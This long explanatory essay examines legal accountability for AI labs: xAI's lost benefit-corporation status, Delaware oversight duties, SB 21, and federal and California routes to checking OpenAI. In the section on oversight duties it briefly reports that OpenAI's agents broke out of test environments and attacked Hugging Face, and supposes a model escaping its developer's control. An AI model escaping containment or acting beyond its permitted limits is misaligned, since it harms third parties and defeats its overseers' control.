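The SpaceX deal changed xAI's legal form again. SpaceX now owns all of X.AI Holdings LLC, the successor to X.AI Holdings Corp. Nevada records seen by CNBC list SpaceX as the LLC's "managing member", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026). Chapter 78B covers only corporations, so a limited liability company can't be a benefit corporation under it. SpaceX would have to convert xAI back into a corporation before restoring the old status, and as the only owner it could remove that status again at any time.

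In its prospectus, SpaceX still describes Grok, xAI's family of AI models, as a core part of a mission to advance "humanity's understanding of the universe" through truth-seeking AI. Like Google's motto in 2004, this statement to investors gives nobody outside the company a right to enforce it.

Musk's pay gives a more concrete idea of what the company rewards. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced a share award he had received from xAI with about 302 million restricted shares. They vest in stages as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, provided it also completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. Neither condition depends on whether the company's AI is safe or good for society.

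### Did losing the status matter?

There is a good case that giving up the status hardly mattered. Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment, but they don't have to favour any of them over shareholders unless the company has declared that a specific benefit comes first. Not For Private Gain made a similar complaint about Delaware's benefit corporations. In Nevada, neither the company nor its directors pay damages for failing to create a public benefit, so a successful plaintiff could hope for a court order and perhaps legal costs.

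Musk's voting control weakened the duty further. He could choose directors who shared his view of what was good for society, and a court would have been very reluctant to replace their view with its own. It is hard to name a decision xAI would have made differently if it had kept the status.

The reporting rules were more useful. A Nevada benefit corporation must send its shareholders a report every year and post it on its website, though it may leave out confidential business information. The report must describe how the company pursued the public benefit and what hindered it. The directors must also state whether, in their opinion, the company failed in any material respect, and if so, how. Delaware doesn't require benefit corporations to report every year or to make their reports public.

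Nevada also requires the company to assess itself against a standard from an independent organisation. Representatives of the industry can hold no more than a third of the seats on that organisation's governing body, and the organisation must consult the public while developing the standard. But the company chooses which standard to use, and nobody has to audit its assessment.

xAI probably owed at least one such report. If its financial year ended in December, the report for 2023 was due by 29 April 2024, or whenever xAI sent shareholders another annual report. No benefit report from xAI seems to be public. Any director, or a holder of 2% of one series, could have sued over a missing report, which is far easier to prove than a failure to benefit society.

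Later reports would have been more interesting. For example, a benefit corporation has to consider the local environment and the communities where it has facilities, so xAI's directors would have had to publish a yearly assessment of the effects of Colossus, its huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The reports might have been promotional, but residents could have compared the claims with their own electricity bills and air quality. A misleading report could also have helped a state attorney general with a consumer protection case.

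xAI's decision to remove the status is weak evidence that the status had any force, because lawyers often simplify a company's structure for investors, and a yearly report is a burden even if nobody reads it. But the decision does suggest that xAI thought the status was more trouble than it was worth, even though at the time it imposed little more than some paperwork and a duty to consider other people's interests.

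Losing the legal duty therefore seems minor, and losing the public report more serious. Nevada law would have let xAI make the commitment much stronger by requiring a larger vote to give up the status or by giving an outside organisation the right to sue. That organisation could have sued for the missing report while xAI was still a benefit corporation, even if it had no vote on giving up the status.

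## How far do judges defer to directors on safety and mission?

A plaintiff with the right to sue still has to persuade a judge that the directors did something wrong. In Delaware, judges start with the business judgment rule. As the court stated it in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the rule presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. While that presumption stands, a judge asks only whether the decision could have had "any rational business purpose", not whether another choice would have been wiser or whether this one ended badly.

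A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, didn't know enough about it or acted in bad faith. Bad faith, which is much worse than poor judgment, usually means that directors knowingly neglected their duties or broke the law, or meant to harm the company.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the directors must prove that the decision met a stricter standard, called entire fairness. They must show that the price was fair and that they dealt fairly. Fair dealing covers matters such as who proposed the deal, who negotiated it and what the people approving it knew. Directors can still win, but a judge who is unsure should rule against them.

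### When founders don't want to maximise profit

*eBay v. Newmark* shows how much the standard of review matters, because the judge applied a different one to each of three decisions by the same two people. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, and eBay owned more than a quarter of the company. In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Six months later, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted three measures against eBay.

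Craigslist's two controlling stockholders changed the board's elections so that only one seat came up each year, which stopped eBay from electing a director by itself. Chancellor William Chandler upheld the change under the business judgment rule. He found that keeping a competitor out of confidential discussions was a rational purpose, and he didn't ask whether there were better ways to achieve it.

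The second measure gave Newmark and Buckmaster one new share for every five on which they granted craigslist a right of first refusal. They approved the deal as directors and received the shares as stockholders, so Chandler required them to prove that it was entirely fair. He cancelled the deal when they couldn't.

The third was a "poison pill", which would dilute the holding of anyone who acquired 15% of the company. It made eBay's stake very hard to sell to a single buyer. Delaware applies an intermediate test to such defences, which requires directors to show that they reasonably saw a threat and responded in proportion. Newmark and Buckmaster said they feared that eBay would buy their shares from their heirs and abandon craigslist's public-service culture. Chandler admired their wish to serve communities but struck down the pill. He wrote that because they had accepted eBay's money in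 a for-profit corporation, they had to promote the corporation's value for all its stockholders.

A founder who controls an ordinary AI company could face the same objection after turning down profits for humanity's sake. But Chandler also wrote that courts won't question a rational judgment that helping other people will eventually benefit stockholders. The founder could therefore justify delaying a dangerous model by pointing to the lawsuits and lost customers that a disaster would bring. Newmark and Buckmaster got into trouble because they openly rejected that connection and used their control to restrict another investor. Anthropic's founders avoid this problem because their company is a public benefit corporation.

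### Why judges defer, and who pays for it

The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company's business. Judges also have practical reasons to defer to directors. They see a decision after it has gone wrong, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time. Directors who had to pay for every failed decision would avoid sensible risks too. Stockholders can protect themselves by spreading their money across many companies, and they can vote for new directors.

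These arguments are much weaker when the harm would fall on people who aren't stockholders. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can release a model that has a 99% chance of earning it $2 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The stockholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected gain is about $1.5 billion ($1.98 billion in expected profit minus $0.5 billion in expected losses). For society as a whole, the release has an expected loss of about $8 billion.

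A board that did this calculation for its stockholders alone would have a rational business purpose. Victims might sue the company, but they couldn't recover money it didn't have. A benefit corporation's directors are supposed to count the other $950 billion too. But a judge would be unlikely to check how much weight they gave it, because the statute protects balancing decisions.

### The duty to watch for danger

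The business judgment rule applies to decisions, so if a board never discussed a danger, a court may have no decision to defer to. Plaintiffs can instead bring a Caremark claim, which alleges that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. The name comes from a 1996 case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients.

A plaintiff can win such a claim by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they had such a system and knowingly ignored problems reported through it. Both require bad faith, so it isn't enough that the directors were careless or that something terrible happened. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) repeats the original case's description of this as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law"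 for a plaintiff.

Plaintiffs' chances improved in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell's ice cream had carried listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a stockholder's claim against the directors (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business, but managers could choose whether to mention it when they reported to the board on operations. The court held that this wasn't enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical", as JD Supra recounts.

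Boeing's stockholders made a very similar case after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. They argued that asking Boeing's own board to sue would be pointless because nine of its twelve directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability themselves, and they had to support this with specific facts before any trial. The main alleged failings closely matched Blue Bell's:

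| Question | Blue Bell | Boeing before April 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a board committee cover safety? | None did | The audit committee mainly covered financial risks |
| Did managers have to report on safety? | They chose what to report | The board had no regular safety reports, and employees had no channel to it |
| Did the board discuss safety regularly? | Its minutes showed no such discussions | It had no schedule for doing so, and its first call after the first crash was optional |
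| What happened to warnings? | Nothing showed that they reached the board | The board delayed its own investigation after the first crash |

Boeing argued that its directors had followed the aircraft's progress through federal safety certification. The Delaware Court of Chancery said they had done so mostly to track production and revenue, and that obeying routine regulations didn't show that the board itself monitored safety. The court let the main claims against the directors proceed, but dismissed all the claims against officers and a claim about the $38.6 million of unvested shares that Boeing's departing chief executive kept.

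The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. That is large for an oversight case but about 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the crisis had cost it, excluding litigation. The money compensated the company, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

After the crashes, Boeing's directors created a committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight, and stockholders sued again. The Court of Chancery dismissed the second suit on 13 August 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith* (2026). Larkin, Bookout and Bannon read the ruling as confirmation that bad faith is hard to plead, even for stockholders who have the company's internal records (*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark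 Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). A board that has built a working safety system is therefore fairly safe from these claims, even if the system misses something serious.

### Does the duty of oversight reach an AI lab?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision, and none seems to have appeared since.

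The reasoning in *Marchand* and the first Boeing case should apply to a company whose main product is a powerful AI model. If the model could escape its developer's control or help someone attack a hospital, that danger is as central to the company's business as listeria was to Blue Bell's. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to deny this, since both have told the public that safety is a reason they exist.

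Unlike AI, food and aircraft have long had detailed safety regulations, and the court in the Boeing case mentioned outside regulation as well as the importance of safety. Judges have been more willing to hold boards responsible for ignoring legal duties than for taking business risks. California's AI safety law, SB 53, narrows this difference because it allows penalties for a company that breaks its own published safety framework. A plaintiff would still have a better case if a lab had broken that law than if it had released a harmful but legal model.

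At OpenAI, a claim that the board made no attempt at oversight would probably fail, because the Safety and Security Committee has existed since before the recapitalization. The directors are more exposed to the claim that they ignored warnings. Before July 2026 they could perhaps say that nobody had told them OpenAI's test environments were unsafe, but they can't say so after the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents broke out again in 2027 and the board's minutes showed no serious discussion of the first attack, the stockholders' case would look a lot like the one against Boeing after its second crash.

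An oversight claim might also avoid the minimum stake needed to sue over a benefit corporation's balancing duty, because the alleged wrong is disloyalty rather than poor balancing. OpenAI would surely argue that the plaintiffs had relabelled a complaint about balancing. If the court rejected that argument, an employee with a few shares could bring the case.

Courts let some of these claims proceed. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss oversight claims involving Teligent, a drug maker (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*). Two months earlier, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers had reached trial, perhaps the first oversight case involving a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled a day later, so the court issued no judgment to guide other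 boards.

### Do charity directors get the same deference?

Judges mostly defer to directors, although a charity's directors have less freedom to choose its goals. The leading Delaware case arose from a family quarrel over the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a charity founded by Fred Kirby's grandfather. Fred ran the foundation and was a director along with his brother and two sisters. He was also its only member, so he could choose new members, and the members elected the directors. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members, and two years later they voted his siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Attorney General Charles Oberly joined them.

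Walsh (1991) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby* that judges cannot second-guess a charity's facially valid decisions any more than a business's. But the people who run a charity also have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and they exceed the charity's powers by doing anything that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. Fred Kirby had been secretive and unfair to his siblings, but he had not threatened the foundation he ran. Under him, its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million, and its yearly grants from $200,000 to $8 million.

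For an AI charity, much would depend on the words "palpable and identifiable". A written warning that a particular model can help people make a particular weapon seems to fit them, but a general worry that the charity is contributing to an AI race probably doesn't, even if that race would eventually do more damage.

Oberly also challenged a deal in which Fred and his siblings had a personal interest. The foundation had exchanged its 15% stake in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for shares in American Express. All four directors owned Alleghany stock, so none of them could approve the exchange independently. Walsh required them to prove its entire fairness and found that they had, because both sides had used market prices.

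Fred and his brother, who also sat on Alleghany's board, had stayed out of that board's vote on the deal. Walsh called this "legally irrelevant" because they had voted for the deal as directors of the foundation while having a reason to favour Alleghany. Walsh's reasoning could matter greatly at OpenAI, where nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation sold its Class N stock to OpenAI Group, those nine would have a similar conflict.

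The directors could probably avoid entire fairness review by leaving the decision to Kolter and Christiano, who serve only the Foundation. Otherwise they would have to prove that the price was fair, which would be difficult because control over an AI lab is an unusual asset with no stock market price. Delaware's attorney general would be the natural person to challenge the deal. Walsh warned that an attorney general who doesn't challenge such a transaction "would effectively ratify it" for the charity's beneficiaries.

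### How did SB 21 change stockholder suits?

In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) amid concern that companies might move to other states, according to Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented the state in the later court case. The law made it harder for stockholders to get company records and easier for directors and controlling stockholders to protect their deals from challenge.

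Delaware stockholders have long been able to demand a company's records before deciding whether to sue. In the first Boeing case, the records included emails between directors and the chief executive. The judge inferred that evidence helpful to the directors didn't exist if it was missing from the records, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021).

Under SB 21, stockholders can normally get only formal documents, such as board minutes, materials prepared for the board and recent annual accounts. To see emails, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes these rules as limits on "vexatious" demands.

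Under SB 21, stockholders can still use minutes to show that a board never discussed safety, the kind of argument that worked against Blue Bell. They will find it much harder to learn that a director received a private warning and did nothing. Attorneys general aren't affected because they can use subpoenas, so the law makes states more important as investigators of AI labs.

The other main change concerns deals between a company and a stockholder who controls it. Judges had generally applied the business judgment rule to such a deal only if independent directors and the other stockholders had both approved it. Under SB 21, either approval is usually enough to prevent a court from blocking the deal or awarding damages. Both are still needed when a controller wants to buy out the other stockholders. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises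 companies to use an informed committee of disinterested directors, a vote of disinterested stockholders, or both.

A stockholder who can choose most of the directors counts as a controller, so the law should cover the OpenAI Foundation's deals with OpenAI Group. The law also protects a contract with a company that some directors partly own, as long as disinterested directors who know the facts approve it in good faith. In a listed company, the law strongly presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found that director independent under the exchange's rules. If OpenAI listed its shares, its board would therefore be certifying its own members' independence, and stockholders could seldom contest its findings.

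Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after the company made a $117 million purchase from its controlling stockholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. The law therefore also applies to past deals, unless a case was already pending or finished by 17 February 2025.

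Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the court upheld sections 1 and 3 of the law, though some summaries say it upheld the whole law. Rutledge had not challenged section 2, which contains the limits on records.

A court can block a deal even if a committee has approved it. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery stopped Cloudflare, an internet services company, from changing its shares to preserve its co-founders' voting control. The court found a reasonable chance that the committee reviewing the plan had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. By November it had allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

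### One release by four kinds of lab

Suppose a lab's safety staff tell the board in writing that a new model can imitate people's voices well enough to fool their banks. They advise a two-month delay, which would cost $1 billion. The seven directors read the report, question the staff for two hours, hear from an outside expert and vote 6–1 to release the model. None of them has a personal stake beyond any ordinary shares in the lab. Criminals then use the model to steal $3 billion from bank customers.

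| Kind of lab | Who could sue over the directors' duties | What the judge would ask | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | Any stockholder who owned shares at the time | Could the release have had a rational business purpose? | Dismissal before trial |
| Listed benefit corporation | Holders of 2% or $2 million of the shares | Was the decision informed and disinterested, and could a sensible person approve it? | Dismissal before trial |
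| OpenAI Group | The Foundation, holders of 2% and perhaps smaller stockholders; the states could sue the Foundation's directors | Did the directors consider only the mission? | A serious case if the records show that revenue mattered |
| Charity that runs the lab itself | The attorney general or the dissenting director | Did the release clearly threaten the charity's purpose? | Probably a win for the directors if they were honest |

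At an ordinary company, the $1 billion is a sufficient purpose. A stockholder would have little reason to sue unless the thefts cost the company more than it had earned. The robbed customers couldn't enforce the directors' duties, though they might have a claim against the company. The result could change if the directors knew that the release broke SB 53, because Delaware judges treat a deliberate decision to break the law as bad faith even when it's profitable.

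A benefit corporation's directors would have had a duty to weigh the bank customers' interests. Two hours of questions and an expert's advice would probably satisfy a judge that they had done so, so the plaintiffs would lose here too. Benefit corporation status would have helped the dissenting director more if she had won the vote. The board could then have openly given up the $1 billion to protect strangers, without claiming that this would eventually enrich the stockholders.

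OpenAI Group's directors may not count the $1 billion in lost revenue as a reason to release the model, because the mission-only rule covers safety decisions. Judges don't defer to a decision that a company's charter forbids. If the minutes listed the lost revenue as a reason, a plaintiff would have direct evidence of a breach. A careful board would instead record only reasons about the mission. The judge would then have to decide whether those were the directors' real reasons, and the best evidence might be in emails that a state could subpoena but a stockholder might never see.

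All this assumes that the Safety and Security Committee had not told the board to wait. If it had, the directors' reasons would hardly matter.

If a charity ran the lab itself, revenue would justify the directors' decision only as far as the money served the charity's purpose. The staff's written warning could help the attorney general show an "identifiable" threat, but a broad purpose such as benefiting humanity would help the directors. They could argue that the model was useful to hundreds of millions of people and that banks could improve their security. A judge who believed them would probably defer to their decision.

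The legal form changes who can sue and which reasons count, but other facts could matter more. If four of the seven directors had owned shares in a customer that wanted the model early, any of these boards might have had to prove that its decision was fair. If the chief executive had removed the warning from the board's papers, the directors would probably escape blame, but the chief executive might not. If the lab had no procedure for telling the board about dangerous models, plaintiffs could make an oversight claim without challenging the release decision.

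### Can judges assess AI safety?

Sceptics have a reasonable case that judges should stay out of AI safety. Bongiorno and colleagues note that AI systems are often "black boxes" whose behaviour is hard to explain, which complicates monitoring inside the company. Researchers who have studied a model for months can disagree about whether it is safe to release. A judge who heard two of them testify would have no obvious way to choose between them, and the model might be obsolete by the time they testified. The first suits against Boeing's directors were filed in 2019, and the court did not rule that they could proceed until September 2021.

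But the judge in that case could compare the dates of the crashes with the board's agendas and see that safety wasn't on them, without having to decide whether the aircraft's software was safe. The judges in *Marchand* didn't need to know much about bacteria either. Questions about who received a report, who stood to profit and whether directors told the truth are the same at an AI lab as anywhere else.

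Judges can also test some claims about the technology. In a 2026 fraud case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled partly against a company that had presented its AI as a working product to attract investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). She did not have to predict what the AI might do in future. California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar question, because the state says the company's public assurances about its tests were false.

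The second view is stronger for most of the failures known so far, but it is less reassuring about a careful board that hears every warning, has nothing to gain personally and honestly decides to take a terrible risk with other people's lives. Judges would probably defer to that board under any of the four legal forms, unless it broke a specific rule such as the one in OpenAI Group's charter. Judges who review procedure can also end up rewarding boards for having committees and tidy minutes. By the time the door plug blew out, Boeing's directors had the safety committee they had previously lacked, and this time they won in court.

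## What other outside routes have been tried or proposed?

Federal agencies don't have to be donors or stockholders to act against an AI lab. But they mostly enforce laws against insiders' profits and false statements, and they can't order directors to put a mission first. In California, campaigners sought laws to protect OpenAI's mission directly, but their main bill and ballot measure both failed.

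### Could the tax authorities act?

The OpenAI Foundation pays no federal income tax because it is supposed to operate for charitable purposes. Nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Loui and Horwitz showed how OpenAI had designed its earlier structure to put those purposes first and protect the exemption. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could revoke the exemption if it concluded that the Foundation now served private interests. In Hawaii, the threat of losing the Bishop Estate's tax exemption helped to remove its trustees.

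Carrying out that threat would mostly hurt the people the charity is meant to help. The Foundation would keep its charter, directors and Class N stock but start paying tax. If it then sold the $130 billion stake it received in 2025, the 21% corporate tax could take up to $27 billion from its charitable work.

The IRS can tax the insiders instead. Under the rules in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, an insider who gets too much from a charity owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if he doesn't correct the deal in time. If a charity pays a director $12 million for land worth $2 million, the director owes $2.5 million in tax and, ignoring interest, must return the $10 million excess. If he returns only $6 million, the 200% tax on the remaining $4 million is $8 million. The charity's managers may owe tax too, according to the IRS's *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions*.

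This would be a strong remedy for self-dealing at the Foundation, but OpenAI Group signs the large commercial contracts. The tax covers benefits that pass through a company the charity controls, so OpenAI could dispute whether a quarter of the shares and the right to choose the board amount to control. The tax also wouldn't apply to directors who honestly decide to release a dangerous model, because they haven't received an excess benefit.

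### Altman's investments and the share sale

In May 2026 members of Congress and state officials took up conflicts of interest at OpenAI. On 8 May James Comer, the chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked the company for a briefing and for its records on such conflicts since 2015 (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Comer cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the fusion company Helion, at more than six times Helion's previous valuation. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021. The committee can demand documents and embarrass a company, but it can't cancel a contract or remove a director. Comer wrote that the inquiry might lead to new laws on nonprofits' conflicts of interest and audits.

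Four days later, ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's planned share offering. Montana's Austin Knudsen led the group, which also included the attorneys general of Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

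The ten officials spoke for investors, whereas California and Delaware had negotiated with OpenAI on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. The officials argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because the funds invest through pools that would include the company. They wanted the SEC to make sure OpenAI disclosed its conflicts of interest and deals with executives.

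The SEC can hold up a share sale while it asks for more disclosure, and it can seek penalties if a company misleads investors. It doesn't decide whether a company is well run. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the SEC by disclosing a conflict without doing anything to resolve it. OpenAI could even describe the mission in its prospectus mainly as a risk to investors, since a director who delays a model for humanity's sake could reduce their returns.

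Disclosure would still help people who care about the mission. Aguilar and Bracy, of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, wrote in July that their group had asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose all its governance risks, including what they might cost investors. They wanted the SEC to pause the offering or impose conditions on it until OpenAI did. A prospectus that explained which decisions count as "safety and security issues" would give both attorneys general a definition they failed to get in 2025. But Aguilar and Bracy noted that the SEC had proposed reducing disclosure for large offerings.

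### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in summer 2026. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them.

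The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones that cause consumers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid. Its cases often end in a consent order, which can last twenty years, require outside audits, and expose the company to large fines if it breaks the order. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A stockholder suing over the balancing duty would be unlikely to achieve as much.

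The FTC can investigate OpenAI Group more easily than the Foundation, because the law generally limits the FTC to organisations that operate for profit. Its authority, unlike a charity regulator's, doesn't depend on OpenAI having a charitable parent.

The investigation can cover a lab's mission if the lab has misled customers about it. For example, the FTC could call it deceptive for a company to advertise that outside experts test every model before release and then skip the tests. But a company that openly told customers it put growth first might abandon its mission without deceiving anybody. A public promise to the government might also be useful evidence. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI and other developers accepted a White House framework in autumn 2026 that includes independent audits. The framework is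 not binding, but the FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to follow it.

The main worry about this route is that the FTC could choose its targets for political reasons, which could make labs more obedient to the government without making them more faithful to their missions. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to confirm this.

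### What happened to AB 501?

On 24 March 2025 Diane Papan, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced AB 501, a bill that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million of revenue over any five years, though it didn't name OpenAI. It would have barred them from becoming for-profit corporations or selling assets worth more than $100 million in total.

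The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a petition for the bill, AB 501, according to Marcus in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*. On 3 April, ten days after introducing it, Papan replaced all its language about nonprofits with rules on aircraft liens, which are creditors' claims on planes (Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025)). The governor signed the bill on 27 September 2026 as a law about lawsuits and liens, according to GovBuddy's *AB 501*.

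The original bill would have protected the mission much more directly than any federal agency could, because a court would not have had to decide whether the directors acted in good faith. But it might have blocked a sale that served the charity's purpose, and it would have done nothing about directors who kept the old structure and neglected the mission. OpenAI would also have argued that California could not stop a Delaware corporation from changing its form.

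### The ballot proposals

Californians can also pass laws by popular vote if enough of them sign a petition. In December 2025 Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI before his death in 2024, proposed a measure with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. It would have covered research charities with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission to benefit the public, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. As first filed, it would have created a state board that could reverse conversions going back to January 2024. It would also have tied a charity's assets to their original purpose even after a transfer.

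The sponsors then amended the measure. The official summary of the new version, the California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026), describes a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board that could define a converted charity's continuing obligations. A charity that controlled a converted business would have had to appoint independent directors and put public benefit ahead of profit. Labs the board supervised would have needed its approval before "materially expanding" their advanced AI's capabilities.

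These terms would have filled the largest gaps in the 2025 deal. Independent directors would have reduced the overlap between OpenAI's two boards, and the approval rule could have covered a model during training, before anyone proposed releasing it. But the terms would have applied only to labs that started as charities. Anthropic and Google could have built the same model without board approval, and future founders would have been discouraged from starting labs as charities.

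The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures. Collecting them would have cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average for California campaigns, and the campaign published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people for help (Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025)). On 14 August 2026, Hackeling notified county officials that the petition had failed for lack of signatures (Hackeling's *Initiative* (2026)).

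Alexander Oldham filed two broader proposals, also in December 2025. One would have created a commission to license AI companies, audit them and approve or deny expansions of their capabilities. The other would have required AI companies to get a state commission's approval for their plans to fulfil their commitments to humanity or the public interest. This requirement might have applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Johnson (2026) reported in CalMatters that one of the two proposals would also have let a commission revoke nonprofit conversions. Neither seems to have reached the November 2026 ballot.

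OpenAI filed its own measure that month, on chatbots and children. The measure included a clause that would cancel competing measures on AI safety, which could have led to a further dispute over whether rules for a converted charity counted as AI safety.

### The request to reopen the 2025 deal

With no new regulator expected, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to use his existing powers. On 6 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, it asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked him to review whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protected those assets, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

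The coalition argued that trial evidence showed OpenAI's leaders judging possible structures for the organization by what they personally stood to gain. Citing Altman's messages with Microsoft executives, it also asked whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's board. Coalition member Orson Aguilar said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta during the 2025 negotiations. At the trial, OpenAI disputed Musk's account of its history, and the jury did not decide who was right.

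If Aguilar is right, Bonta would have a good argument that California's promise not to object no longer binds the state, because it relied on OpenAI's information. Otherwise, he would have to explain why a price he accepted in October 2025 had become unfair seven months later.

Aguilar and Bracy wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Moelis analysed the deal for Delaware, but its valuation is not public. A stock market listing won't settle the question, because share prices will show what the Foundation's stake is worth but not the value of what it gave up in return, which was the profits above the old caps.

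If a new appraisal found a shortfall, a court might order OpenAI Group to issue more shares to the Foundation. At a valuation of $852 billion, each extra percentage point of ownership would be worth about $8.5 billion. The extra shares would give the Foundation more money but would not make its directors more independent. By July, Bonta's office had confirmed to the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI. But there is no public sign of a new appraisal, and his November lawsuit is about unsafe testing.

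### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Groups that campaign against a lab can also be drawn into its lawsuits. By October 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it as part of the Musk case, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. A man came to Johnston's home with the documents one August evening, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (The Verge, 2025).

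Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed Musk's request for an injunction, said a sheriff's deputy served him at dinnertime. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, the California AI safety bill Encode supported. Calvin accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*). Johnston said that the Midas Project had never taken money from Musk, and that insurers had refused to cover it because of news about the subpoena (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*).

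OpenAI executive Jason Kwon replied that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He said sending a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it fitted with other standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his account.

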